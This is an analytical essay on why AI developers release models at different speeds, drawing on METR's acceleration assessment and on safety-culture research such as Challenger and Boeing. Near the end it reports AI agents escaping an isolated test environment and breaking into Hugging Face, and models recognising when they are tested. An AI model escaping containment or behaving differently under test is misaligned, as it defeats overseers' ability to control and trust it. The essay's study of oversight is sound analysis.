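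Completely new models took much longer. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and made Gemini 4 Argon generally available on 13 October 2026, nearly eleven months later. Neither was adapted from an earlier model. Google had planned to launch the new flagship in June, according to Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist*, and several Gemini leaders left in August. SemiAnalysis then put Google's chance of matching the best models again at zero. When Argon came out, it set a record on a test of long software tasks, according to Google's figures in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Google had released three more models, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, by 18 November 2026.

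The August reorganisation probably didn't contribute much to this. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that Kavukcuoglu attributed much of the improvement to investments and bets made six or seven months before a November interview, which means April or May, before the change of leadership. The reorganisation should still mean fewer managers to consult, because it put the models, the Gemini app and the developer teams under one person who reports to Pichai, according to The Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum*.

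Also in April, Brin told hundreds of employees at a meeting that DeepMind had to move faster, as Anthropic pulled ahead with Claude Mythos (Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) cites a person familiar with the remarks). Brin's memos, quoted by Turing Post, called for Google to "urgently bridge the gap" in AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and for 60-hour weeks, which raise output without reducing friction.

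The government caused part of the final delay before release. Google announced Argon on 30 September but at first gave access only to trusted cybersecurity partners, while it took part in the US government's pre-release access process and adjusted its safeguards. It made Argon generally available 13 days later. Access to Carbon was restricted for the same 13 days.

### Google's account of its own pace

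AI tools are another possible explanation for the faster releases. AI wrote 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Pichai said one complicated code migration took a sixth of the time it would have taken a year earlier.

A faster migration doesn't mean faster research, however. In its October 2026 safety report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives the details:

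- AI agents handled 11.9% of proposed code changes entirely by themselves in September, up from 7.5% in April. The other 88% or so still needed a human to steer or contribute, and people checked every change before release.
- Humans remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out what had gone wrong in training.
- An internal index of Gemini's abilities, built from 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. The difference was not statistically significant.
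- Argon scored above the trend, which the company put down to more investment and computing power.

The report also relied on a survey of only 12 senior managers and specialists. A rate of improvement about 30% higher would matter a lot if real, and a result that isn't significant doesn't rule it out. Still, the figures suggest that in the autumn of 2026 Google's researchers limited new models more than the speed of writing code did.

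In November, however, Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that AI's help in building its successors was driving the recent leap in Gemini's abilities, as Mathur (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. According to Xataka's account of the interview, he also credited this help with the faster pace of releases, but didn't explain how Google used it or call it the only cause.

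The two accounts may both be right. The report mostly covers work up to September, before the later models came out. Google also adapted Hydrogen and Neon from Carbon, which it had based on Argon, so releases could become more frequent without research getting faster. However, the two sources have different incentives. Slow acceleration is reassuring in a safety report, while an executive whose parent company plans to spend about $205 billion in a year has reason to emphasise progress. The report deserves more weight for now because it contains measurements.

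According to Jacobs in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, Google let some DeepMind teams use Anthropic's Claude Code alongside Google's own models, which reportedly caused friction among employees over standards and strategy.

### Meta and Microsoft

Meta went further than Google in trying to recreate a small company inside a large one. In June 2025 it put its AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, and offered a few researchers pay reportedly worth more than $100 million each. It placed many of the recruits in a small group called TBD Lab. In October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs elsewhere in the division, and Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision.

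That directly tries to reduce the number of people to consult, and it attracts staff mainly with money rather than a mission. It's hard to tell whether it made Meta faster, because the managers, the budget and the models all changed at about the same time. It may not have produced much sense of common purpose, though the evidence here is one visitor's impression. The journalist Manthorpe writes in *Notes on Anthropic* that Anthropic feels like a start-up where everyone is working towards the same mission, and that people who have worked at Meta recently couldn't take this for granted.

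Microsoft is better evidence against the idea that size makes a firm slow. It had more than 200,000 employees when it launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT and six weeks before Bard. Bing had a small share of the search market, so Microsoft had little advertising revenue to lose and a chance to take some from Google. The comparison somewhat overstates Microsoft's speed, because OpenAI had already done the slow work of building the model.

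Smaller companies also need emergencies to concentrate their efforts. OpenAI, which has a few thousand employees and a stated mission, declared its own "code red" in December 2025 when Gemini was gaining on it (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). Size makes delay more likely, but a large firm can move quickly on a few projects if its leaders are willing to disrupt the others.

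### What the faster reviews could miss

Google's reviews were meant to find harms such as privacy failures, security holes and unfair treatment of particular groups. In April 2023, The New York Times reported that two reviewers had tried to stop the launch of Bard the previous month because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Google released Bard that March as an experiment. In February, an advertisement for Bard had included a false claim about a space telescope, and Alphabet had lost about $100 billion of market value in a day.

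Microsoft had trouble just as quickly. Its Bing chatbot became hostile or erratic in long conversations, and within two weeks of the launch the company limited their length. Longer testing with ordinary users might have revealed the problem before the launch.

A slower review might not have caught the fault that led Google to suspend Gemini's pictures of people in February 2024. The model had produced historically inaccurate images, including racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi period. Google had tuned it to show a range of people but failed to allow for requests where that made no sense. A reviewer checking only for a lack of diversity could have approved the model.

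Some of the time Google saved may have been waste, such as waiting for a reviewer who would have approved the project anyway. Letting a team review its own work is riskier, because it removes the person with the least stake in the launch date. Google also later came to treat some of its paperwork as something that could follow a launch. In March 2025, for example, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro before the model's safety report, a lapse that Fortune (2025) criticised.

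## How much of Anthropic's speed its mission explains

Olson's column measured Anthropic's speed by the products and features it launched in one month. New models are a better measure, because a developer has to train and test each one and can't easily inflate the count. Anthropic's model releases can also be compared with those of its rivals.

### Release dates

The table lists the main versions of each developer's leading models from January 2025 to November 2026. It leaves out test versions, smaller and cheaper models, and models such as Claude Mythos that only selected customers can use. The median gap is the middle value when the gaps between releases are sorted by length.

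| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Opus 4 (22 May) | GPT-4.5 (27 Feb), GPT-4.1 (14 Apr) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar) | Grok 3 (17 Feb) |
| Jun–Nov 2025 | Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.1 (12 Nov) | Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov) | Grok 4 (9 Jul), Grok 4.1 (17 Nov) |
| Dec 2025–May 2026 | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May) | GPT-5.2 (11 Dec), GPT-5.3-Codex (5 Feb), GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (by Apr) | – |
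| Jun–Nov 2026 | Fable 5 (Jun), Fable 5.1 (1 Sep), Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | GPT-5.6 (summer), GPT-6 Astra (autumn), GPT-6.2 Astra (Nov) | Gemini 4 Argon (13 Oct) | Grok 4.5 (8 Jul), Grok 4.7 (21 Sep) |
| **Median gap** | about 10 weeks | 7–9 weeks | 6–8 months | about 4½ months |

On this count Anthropic is fast, but OpenAI releases leading models at least as often. The medians are rough because they depend on what counts as a main version. If Anthropic's smaller models are included, its median for the period up to May 2026 is 55 days. Google's figure changes far more if Flash and image models are included. By that count, Google released 25 main versions of Gemini in these 23 months, an average of one every four weeks.

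Anthropic and OpenAI have both started releasing leading models slightly more often, and have sped up by similar amounts. The average gap between Anthropic's releases was 68 days up to November 2025 and 58 days after that. OpenAI's was 72 days up to December 2025 and has been about 56 since. So Anthropic doesn't seem to have gained on its closest rival in release frequency.

Release speed also includes how soon a finished model reaches users, which is much harder to observe. Three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so by early November one of them had been finished for at least three months without being released. Anthropic may have been testing it, found it too expensive to offer, or preferred to use it internally first. The company doesn't release every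 model as soon as it can.

Counts of products and features can give a very different impression of speed from counts of models. Anthropic said it launched more than 30 products and features in January 2026, but it released no new model that month. Opus 4.5 had come out in November, and Opus 4.6 followed on 5 February. One of the January launches was Claude Cowork, which does for office work roughly what Claude Code does for programming. Anthropic released it as a preview, and its developers said Claude Code had written most of it. A simple count gives Cowork the same weight as a new button. Anthropic also decides whether to announce five changes together or separately, and whether to count an unfinished preview as a launch.

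The count may still be meaningful, because a company that ships 30 things in a month probably doesn't spend long arguing about each one. But the same number could come from better tools, more engineers working on products, or a lower standard for release.

### What people at Anthropic credit

Almost all the direct evidence that the mission speeds up Anthropic's releases comes from people who work there, chiefly Amodei and Cherny, and they have an interest in the company's reputation. Their testimony is good evidence that management works hard to keep people in agreement, but much weaker evidence that this makes releases faster. Amodei's remark that people at other AI companies work against one another is also a competitor's opinion.

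Amodei's work on culture, including the twice-monthly talks, takes 40% of his time, or two days of a five-day week. A chief executive who didn't need to maintain the culture could spend those days on decisions that are waiting for approval. The work still saves time overall if the agreement it produces saves the rest of the company more than two days a week in total, which seems likely with thousands of employees.

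Staff retention is also ambiguous evidence for the theory. Anthropic was valued at $183 billion in September 2025 (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*), and its market value was $1.75 trillion in November 2026. Its value rose more than ninefold in 14 months, although new shares diluted the gain for existing owners. Employees still waiting to receive some of their shares therefore had a strong financial reason to stay, whatever they thought of the mission. Better evidence of commitment would be employees who turned down more money elsewhere, or who stayed after they could sell their shares.

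### METR's assessment

The best outside evidence about Anthropic's pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, dated 5 November. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff surveys, and records that attributed progress to particular staff, and it held about 15 interviews. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although developers give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

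METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that there was about as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it. Using the confidential evidence as well, METR judged overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

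METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models had not caused the acceleration. It thought Anthropic's own use of AI was likely responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, a Reuters story, gives METR's estimate of that majority as "perhaps 80 per cent", and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives it as about 80%. Both add that METR considered the figure very uncertain. METR wrote only "a majority" in its summary, so 80% is best treated as a rough guess.

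Anthropic also had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's text, METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal, and says that much of the hidden evidence allowed several interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research, but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

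The result was awkward for Anthropic because Amodei had called for a slowdown in September, but also convenient because the company was about to sell shares. It still deserves a good deal of weight because the outsiders who reached it saw far more than anyone else has. But nobody else can check the breakdown of causes, which is the part most relevant to the mission.

### What is left after AI's share

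METR's estimate leaves roughly a fifth of the increase in Anthropic's rate of improvement to be explained by factors other than AI. The rate rose from 1 to 1.9, an increase of 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that, it added 0.72, and everything else added 0.18. Without the extra help from AI, Anthropic would have been improving at about 1.2 times its old rate.

The answer changes with the inputs:

| Total rate compared with before | AI's share of the increase | Rate left for everything else |
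|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.18 |
| 1.9 | 51% | 1.44 |
| 1.5 | 80% | 1.10 |
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.36 |

This adds the causes together, but they could instead multiply, as they would if better tools made every researcher more productive. If the 80% is a share of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, the remaining 20% is a factor of 1.9 to the power 0.2, or about 1.14.

The mission can't explain all of that remainder, which also includes the effects of new research ideas, additional staff, better data and anything else that changed. METR listed non-AI factors among the things it might have underweighted, along with the possibility that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, Todd had already suggested something similar in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, where he noted that part of the jump could have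 been catching up because Anthropic had previously been behind on the Epoch index.

There is also a more basic reason why METR's assessment can't settle how much the mission matters. Suppose the rate of improvement is

*r* = *m* × *a* × *k*,

where *m* is the effect of the mission, *a* is the effect of AI tools and *k* is the effect of everything else. METR compared Anthropic with its own past. If *m* was the same in both periods, it cancels out of the comparison:

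*r*₂₀₂₆ / *r*₂₀₂₅ = (*a*₂₀₂₆ × *k*₂₀₂₆) / (*a*₂₀₂₅ × *k*₂₀₂₅).

METR would have measured the same 1.9 whether the mission had made Anthropic 30% faster in every year since its founding or had not made it faster at all.

METR also measured the growth of capabilities, which need not translate into more releases. The capabilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but the average gap between releases of its leading models shrank only from 68 days to 58. The unreleased models make it hard to argue that the trend had one jump at Mythos and was otherwise unchanged, though in thezvi's reading someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue this. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the technical report for its small model Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that nobody outside the company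 could use.

### How much AI tools help

Estimates by Anthropic's staff are much larger than METR's. In informal polls, people using the strongest internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR regarded these polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. METR (2026) had earlier criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions, in a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report.

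Output figures are harder to dismiss but still flawed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase still implies that coding agents more than double what an individual researcher can do.

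Making engineers several times as fast doesn't make the company several times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain as AI help worth as much as having every technical employee do everything, including thinking and meetings, at four times the speed. It describes such a gain as very unlikely. The discussion on LessWrong adds that once the tightest bottleneck is widened, the next one limits how fast work can proceed.

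For example, suppose AI speeds up tasks that take half of a project's time, making them 12 times as fast. The project still takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of the original time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. The half is invented, but the example shows how staff could honestly claim 12 times and METR could honestly estimate about 2 times. The half that AI doesn't speed up would include some of the delays that a shared mission is supposed to reduce, such as waiting for decisions. As AI speeds up the other work, those delays take up a larger share of the remaining time, so agreement among staff becomes more valuable. That would be a reason to expect the mission to matter more in future than it has so far.

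AI's contribution also seems to be recent. When Anthropic described Mythos Preview's jump in capabilities in April 2026, it wrote that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance" (quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*). This matches METR's view that causes other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025. A motivated staff with few internal quarrels might produce better research, so human research is probably the most promising place to look for an effect of the mission on Anthropic's speed.

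But the whole field was speeding up at the time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. All the large developers were building such models, whatever their missions, so a good part of Anthropic's progress before April probably had the same cause as its rivals' progress.

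Google's staff also had strong AI tools in the later period. The pace of Google's internal index rose by about 30%, a statistically uncertain increase, while the pace of Anthropic's rose by about 90%. The two indexes contain different tests and the periods don't match, so the gap may mean little. If the gap is real, Anthropic got more out of AI than Google did, perhaps because it had better coding models or handed more work over to them.

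A shared mission could have helped Anthropic adopt AI tools. Google's teams reportedly quarrelled over who could use Claude Code, whereas Anthropic's engineers were all using their own company's product. If staff who trust each other adopt new tools with less argument, part of the 80% that METR attributes to AI is also due to the mission. This is speculative, and people don't need to believe in AI safety to use their own company's product. But the possibility means that METR's figure for AI doesn't strictly limit how much other causes contributed.

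AI tools can also reduce internal friction without agreement about purpose. Shibu describes a study in which Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 people in August 2025. Staff often asked Claude questions they would once have asked a colleague. This meant fewer interruptions and less waiting for answers, but it also left fewer opportunities for mentoring and collaboration, through which Ouchi's clans pass on their traditions. The tools could therefore make a shared culture both less necessary and harder to maintain.

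### Coding, size and computing power

Mallaby's explanation, that Anthropic concentrated on coding tools for business customers, has become stronger as AI assistance has grown. Anthropic's engineers use the product it sells, so improving Claude Code also speeds up the company's own work. A developer focused on video or companionship would benefit much less in this way. A narrow range of products also means fewer teams competing for staff and computing power, which reduces friction whether or not people share a mission.

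xAI's recent record offers a small test. Since Grok 4.5, it has developed its models with Cursor, a maker of coding tools that is now part of the company. Grok 4.7 followed Grok 4.5 after 75 days, whereas every earlier gap in the table was at least 131 days. This is a single gap, and Cursor brought engineers and data with it as well as a focus on coding. Still, xAI sped up after a change of product and without a change of mission, as Mallaby's explanation would predict.

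Small size seems a less convincing explanation for Anthropic's speed. xAI had about 1,200 employees in 2025, fewer than half as many as Anthropic, and released leading models about half as often. OpenAI was about twice Anthropic's size in early 2026 and released leading models slightly more often. Having only a few thousand employees may help a developer release models faster than Google, but among the smaller developers, size and speed have no obvious relationship.

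Revenue per employee is a poor way to compare AI developers. Their customers pay largely for computing power, which doesn't appear in the headcount. A company that rents twice as many chips and sells their use can double its revenue without hiring anyone or settling disputes any faster. High revenue per employee would mainly show that demand for the models is strong and the business relies more on machines than staff.

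Computing power remains important. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's faster progress, but compute was still growing, and a developer without that growth would probably have fallen behind. Todd suggested at the time that Mythos might reflect an unusually large increase in compute, since it cost about five times as much to use and so might be about five times as large. METR's later finding makes this a poor explanation for the whole year's progress, although it could still help explain that one model.

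The finding is also limited to training, but developers need computing power for experiments and for the AI agents that help their staff. METR had figures on Anthropic's spending on those agents. A company that can afford to run many agents for each engineer will get more from AI than one that has to ration them. Some of what METR attributed to AI therefore depends on money and chips, which Anthropic's investors and customers supplied.

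### Twice the staff

Anthropic's growth during 2026 is a natural test of the friction theory, because it must have made it harder for staff to agree. Shibu puts the company's headcount at 3,000 in December 2025, while other estimates range from 2,000 to 2,500. By November 2026 it had 5,300 employees, 1.8 to 2.7 times as many, and even on the highest starting figure at least 43% of them had joined since December.

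Anthropic's growth in staff should have slowed it down if a lack of disputes was the main reason for its speed. The number of pairs of employees who could disagree more than tripled, and much of the staff had little time to absorb the culture. But the time between releases of its leading models fell slightly, and their capabilities improved about twice as fast as before.

Several explanations fit:

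- Anthropic may have hired people who already believed in the mission, so that agreement didn't fall much.
- Agreement may have fallen, but without much effect because it was never an important source of speed.
- AI tools and the extra staff may have more than made up for a real loss of agreement.

The last of these seems most likely, because there is independent evidence that AI tools had a large effect. It also tells us the least about the mission, because the tools would be hiding a loss of speed. Anthropic could test the mission's effect by comparing approval times in teams of mostly new staff with those in established teams that use the same tools. If the mission matters as much as management believes, the established teams should settle similar questions noticeably faster.

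### Rivals that are also fast

OpenAI is the most important comparison because it releases leading models at least as often as Anthropic, and its mission statement no longer mentions safety. It still has a stated purpose beyond profit, which many of its staff may believe in, so this is evidence about safety missions and not about missions in general. xAI is a more extreme case. It began offering Grok to selected users in November 2023, eight months after its founding and after what the company described as two months of training. Anthropic started in 2021 and first offered Claude to selected users in March 2023. But xAI started when much more was known about how to build a chatbot, and Musk has admitted that the company trained Grok partly on the output of OpenAI's models.

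A developer can therefore be fast without a strong safety mission. Anthropic might still be slower without its own, since rivals may reach a similar pace by other means, such as OpenAI's "code red" or Musk's direct control. It is fairer to compare the companies' output relative to their staff. In early 2026 Anthropic was releasing leading models almost as often as OpenAI with about half the staff. OpenAI had a large consumer business to run and Anthropic focused on coding, which may explain some of the difference, but a lack of internal friction at Anthropic could plausibly have contributed too. This is a better argument for the mission than a count of 30 launches, but it has since weakened. By November Anthropic had more employees than OpenAI did at the start of the year, and it was releasing leading models no more often than in the spring.

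## How a shared mission affects the checks on a release

Agreement on a mission may make approvals quicker, but that is welcome only if reviewers still catch serious flaws. Researchers have found a strong shared culture both in some of the hazardous workplaces with the best safety records and behind some of the best-known disasters.

### Shared culture as safeguard and hazard

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company. They called these high-reliability organisations because they do dangerous work at speed with far fewer serious accidents than expected. On a carrier, planes land about a minute apart on a short deck crowded with fuel and weapons, and many of the crew are young and new. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), which La Porte and Roberts wrote with Gene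 Rochlin, reports that even the lowest-ranking sailors on deck must stop flights if they see a danger. They don't need a superior's permission and aren't punished for a false alarm.

In *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability* (1987), the psychologist Karl Weick explained how this can work. People can't learn by trial and error where one mistake could be catastrophic. But if they have all absorbed the same assumptions, leaders can let whoever is on the spot decide and still expect the decisions to fit together. This is close to Ouchi's clan, except that Weick also wanted team members to notice different things, because a uniform team sees less. On this view, people should agree about how much safety matters while differing about where the danger lies.

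The psychologist Irving Janis took a dark view of close-knit groups in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). In groupthink, members want unanimity so much that they stop appraising their options realistically. In Janis's best-known case, several of President Kennedy's advisers kept their doubts to themselves before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. One symptom of groupthink is an unquestioned belief in the group's own morality. This seems a particular risk at a developer with a safety mission, because people who know that their colleagues mean well may be slow to doubt their decisions.

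Janis chose cases whose outcomes were already known, and later laboratory experiments gave mixed support to the idea that cohesion causes groupthink. Janis thought that much the same advisers did well in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, after Kennedy changed how they debated. So a cohesive group can make good decisions if its procedures bring out disagreement.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the optimistic theory against the record of the US nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The forces had discipline, backup systems and an obvious reason to avoid accidents, but Sagan found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a launch from Cuba because someone had run a test tape just as a satellite came into view. Sagan also found that units played down their mistakes out of loyalty, so the wider organisation learned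 less from those mistakes.

Sagan's pessimism seems more accurate for AI developers. A carrier crew repeats similar operations thousands of times and sees most errors immediately, and the navy doesn't lose customers when a sailor stops the flights. A developer releases a leading model every couple of months at most, each one differs from the last, and a flaw can go unnoticed for a long time. The carrier studies still show that a shared culture worked alongside an individual right to stop the work, a right that a mission doesn't provide by itself.

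### Five reviewers and one blind spot

Reviewers catch fewer flaws as a group if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a release has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and each of five reviewers has a 30% chance of catching it. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss the flaw about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so it gets through in about 1.7% of releases. If they all miss the same flaws, five reviewers catch no more than one would, and a flaw gets through in 7% of releases.

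The optimistic theory implies that commitment makes each reviewer more careful. Suppose it raises the chance of catching a flaw to 0.5:

| Each reviewer's chance of catching the flaw | Releases with an undetected flaw, independent reviewers | Releases with an undetected flaw, one shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 5% |

Five committed reviewers who think as one are therefore about three times as likely to let a flaw through as five less careful reviewers who think separately. Most real groups will fall somewhere in between. If the committed reviewers think as one about some flaws and separately about the rest, they do better than the less careful group as long as the shared blind spot covers fewer than about 29% of flaws. A mission can improve the checks, then, but only if it leaves people fairly independent. (Reviewers who agree may also gather less evidence,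 as Van den Steen's model predicts.)

An outside reviewer helps most when the inside reviewers are most alike. A sixth reviewer who is independent of the others and catches 30% of flaws would cut the undetected share from 7% to 4.9% in the group with one shared blind spot, but only from 1.7% to 1.2% in the independent group. The reduction is about four times as large in the first group.

Anthropic's early staff probably had much in common. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to try to do the most good. Former employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. In the example, growth could make the average reviewer less careful but the group more independent, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

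### From Challenger and Boeing to AI

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance, in which breaches of a safety norm come to seem normal because no disaster has followed, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching Challenger the next morning because they feared that the rubber O-ring seals would fail in freezing weather. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

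Engineers had been recording eroded seals for years, but the erosion looked more acceptable after each safe flight. That night, managers also compared only the flights with damaged seals, which showed no clear link between damage and temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without seal damage and found an obvious link. Seals had been damaged on all four flights with joints at about 17°C or colder, but on only three of the 20 flights with joints at about 19°C or warmer.

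In Vaughan's account, the people who approved the Challenger launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe, so good intentions are a weak defence against this kind of failure.

Boeing came under commercial pressure when Airbus announced a more efficient rival to the 737. Boeing modified the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, which saved time and spared airlines expensive simulator training. The new version's larger engines changed how the plane handled, and Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down. During development, engineers gave MCAS more authority and let it depend on a single sensor, and at each step someone assessed the change as acceptable. Faulty sensor readings then activated MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

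Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, draw four mechanisms from these cases and the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, and argue that all four are at work in AI. They acknowledge that they are reasoning by analogy. All three cases ended in disaster, so they can show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to failure. The paper also cites a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in every industry it covered, from oil to healthcare. This finding makes it more plausible that AI developers have them too, but doesn't show how often they cause failures.

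The first mechanism is production pressure, which gradually shifts the burden of proof from those who want to proceed to those who want to wait. There is no serious doubt that AI developers face this pressure. Amodei himself warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The shift is less well established. Barkett and colleagues say it has already happened, but three of the four works they cite as evidence were published from 2014 to 2018, before today's developers had products to release. Google's "Green Lane" for faster reviews is better evidence, although it concerns one company in 2023. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast competitors, but he feared it would because he believed a company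 under pressure to race has to cut corners.

False assurance from prior success means mistaking the absence of disaster for proof of safety. The space shuttle completed 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster. If each flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 safe flights (0.96 to the 24th power). Anthropic released 11 leading models between January 2025 and November 2026. If each had carried a 5% chance of catastrophe, there would still have been a 57% chance that none of the 11 caused one. More capable models may also bring dangers their predecessors lacked, so the older releases are even weaker evidence that the next one is safe.

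Safety tests can also give false assurance. Coxon told Axios that models now know when people are testing them, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret. Whether developers have been complacent about such warnings is less clear. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents built by OpenAI escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Amodei responded that every leading developer should act as if this had happened to it. But Anthropic had raised its own risk estimate for Mythos 5.1 after incidents in its tests, and released the model anyway. That could be careful judgment or a sign that the company was starting to treat such incidents as normal.

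The third mechanism is structural secrecy, in which the division of labour and layers of management keep warnings from people who could act on them. At Three Mile Island, operators had got used to handling small faults informally, and the people with authority never learned what those faults implied. Barkett and colleagues infer that something similar happens at AI developers, mainly from the departures of safety researchers. I would expect particular test results to go unseen by decision-makers in any large company, but there is little direct evidence of this.

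The general danger is well known at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Stanciuc (2026), *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

The fourth mechanism, the erosion of independent oversight, is the best supported by evidence. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis for the US aviation regulator, and the regulator's managers overruled its engineers when they objected. AI developers likewise write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether the results permit a release. "Erosion" is slightly misleading here, because AI never had a strong regulator. After three incidents involving its models, Anthropic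 said that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented them. US congressman Greg Casar replied in a letter to the company that nobody outside it could evaluate this claim while it withheld the logs (Casar 2026).

Anthropic has since promised to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The access should help with blind spots if the evaluators stay independent. Barkett and colleagues recommend evaluators who can get access without a developer's cooperation, but METR still needs that cooperation.

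The paper acknowledges that its evidence also fits companies that are learning under difficult conditions, and that AI developers are much more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were. It proposes distinguishing the two kinds of company by what leads them to change their safety rules. A company that is learning should revise its rules when it gets new safety information, while one that is normalising deviance should loosen them when rivals act.

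### The case for staying at the frontier

Production pressure usually works against a safety mission, but at an AI developer it can also come from the mission, when the company argues that careful developers must build the most advanced models to make them safe. Coxon described Anthropic's version of this argument in his resignation thread, quoted by Khaleej Times: "They believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". A reviewer who asks for a delay then has to answer a safety objection as well as a commercial one, because waiting might let a less careful company take the lead.

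A simple calculation shows when the argument for releasing early holds. Suppose a company is sure to lead if it releases now, with a 2% risk of catastrophe. Waiting a month would cut that risk to 1%, but give a rival a 10% chance of taking the lead. If the risk of catastrophe with the rival in the lead is 8%, waiting brings the total risk to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%, so the company should wait. If the rival's risk is 15%, the total is 2.4%, and the company should release now. The two options are equally risky when the rival's risk is 11%.

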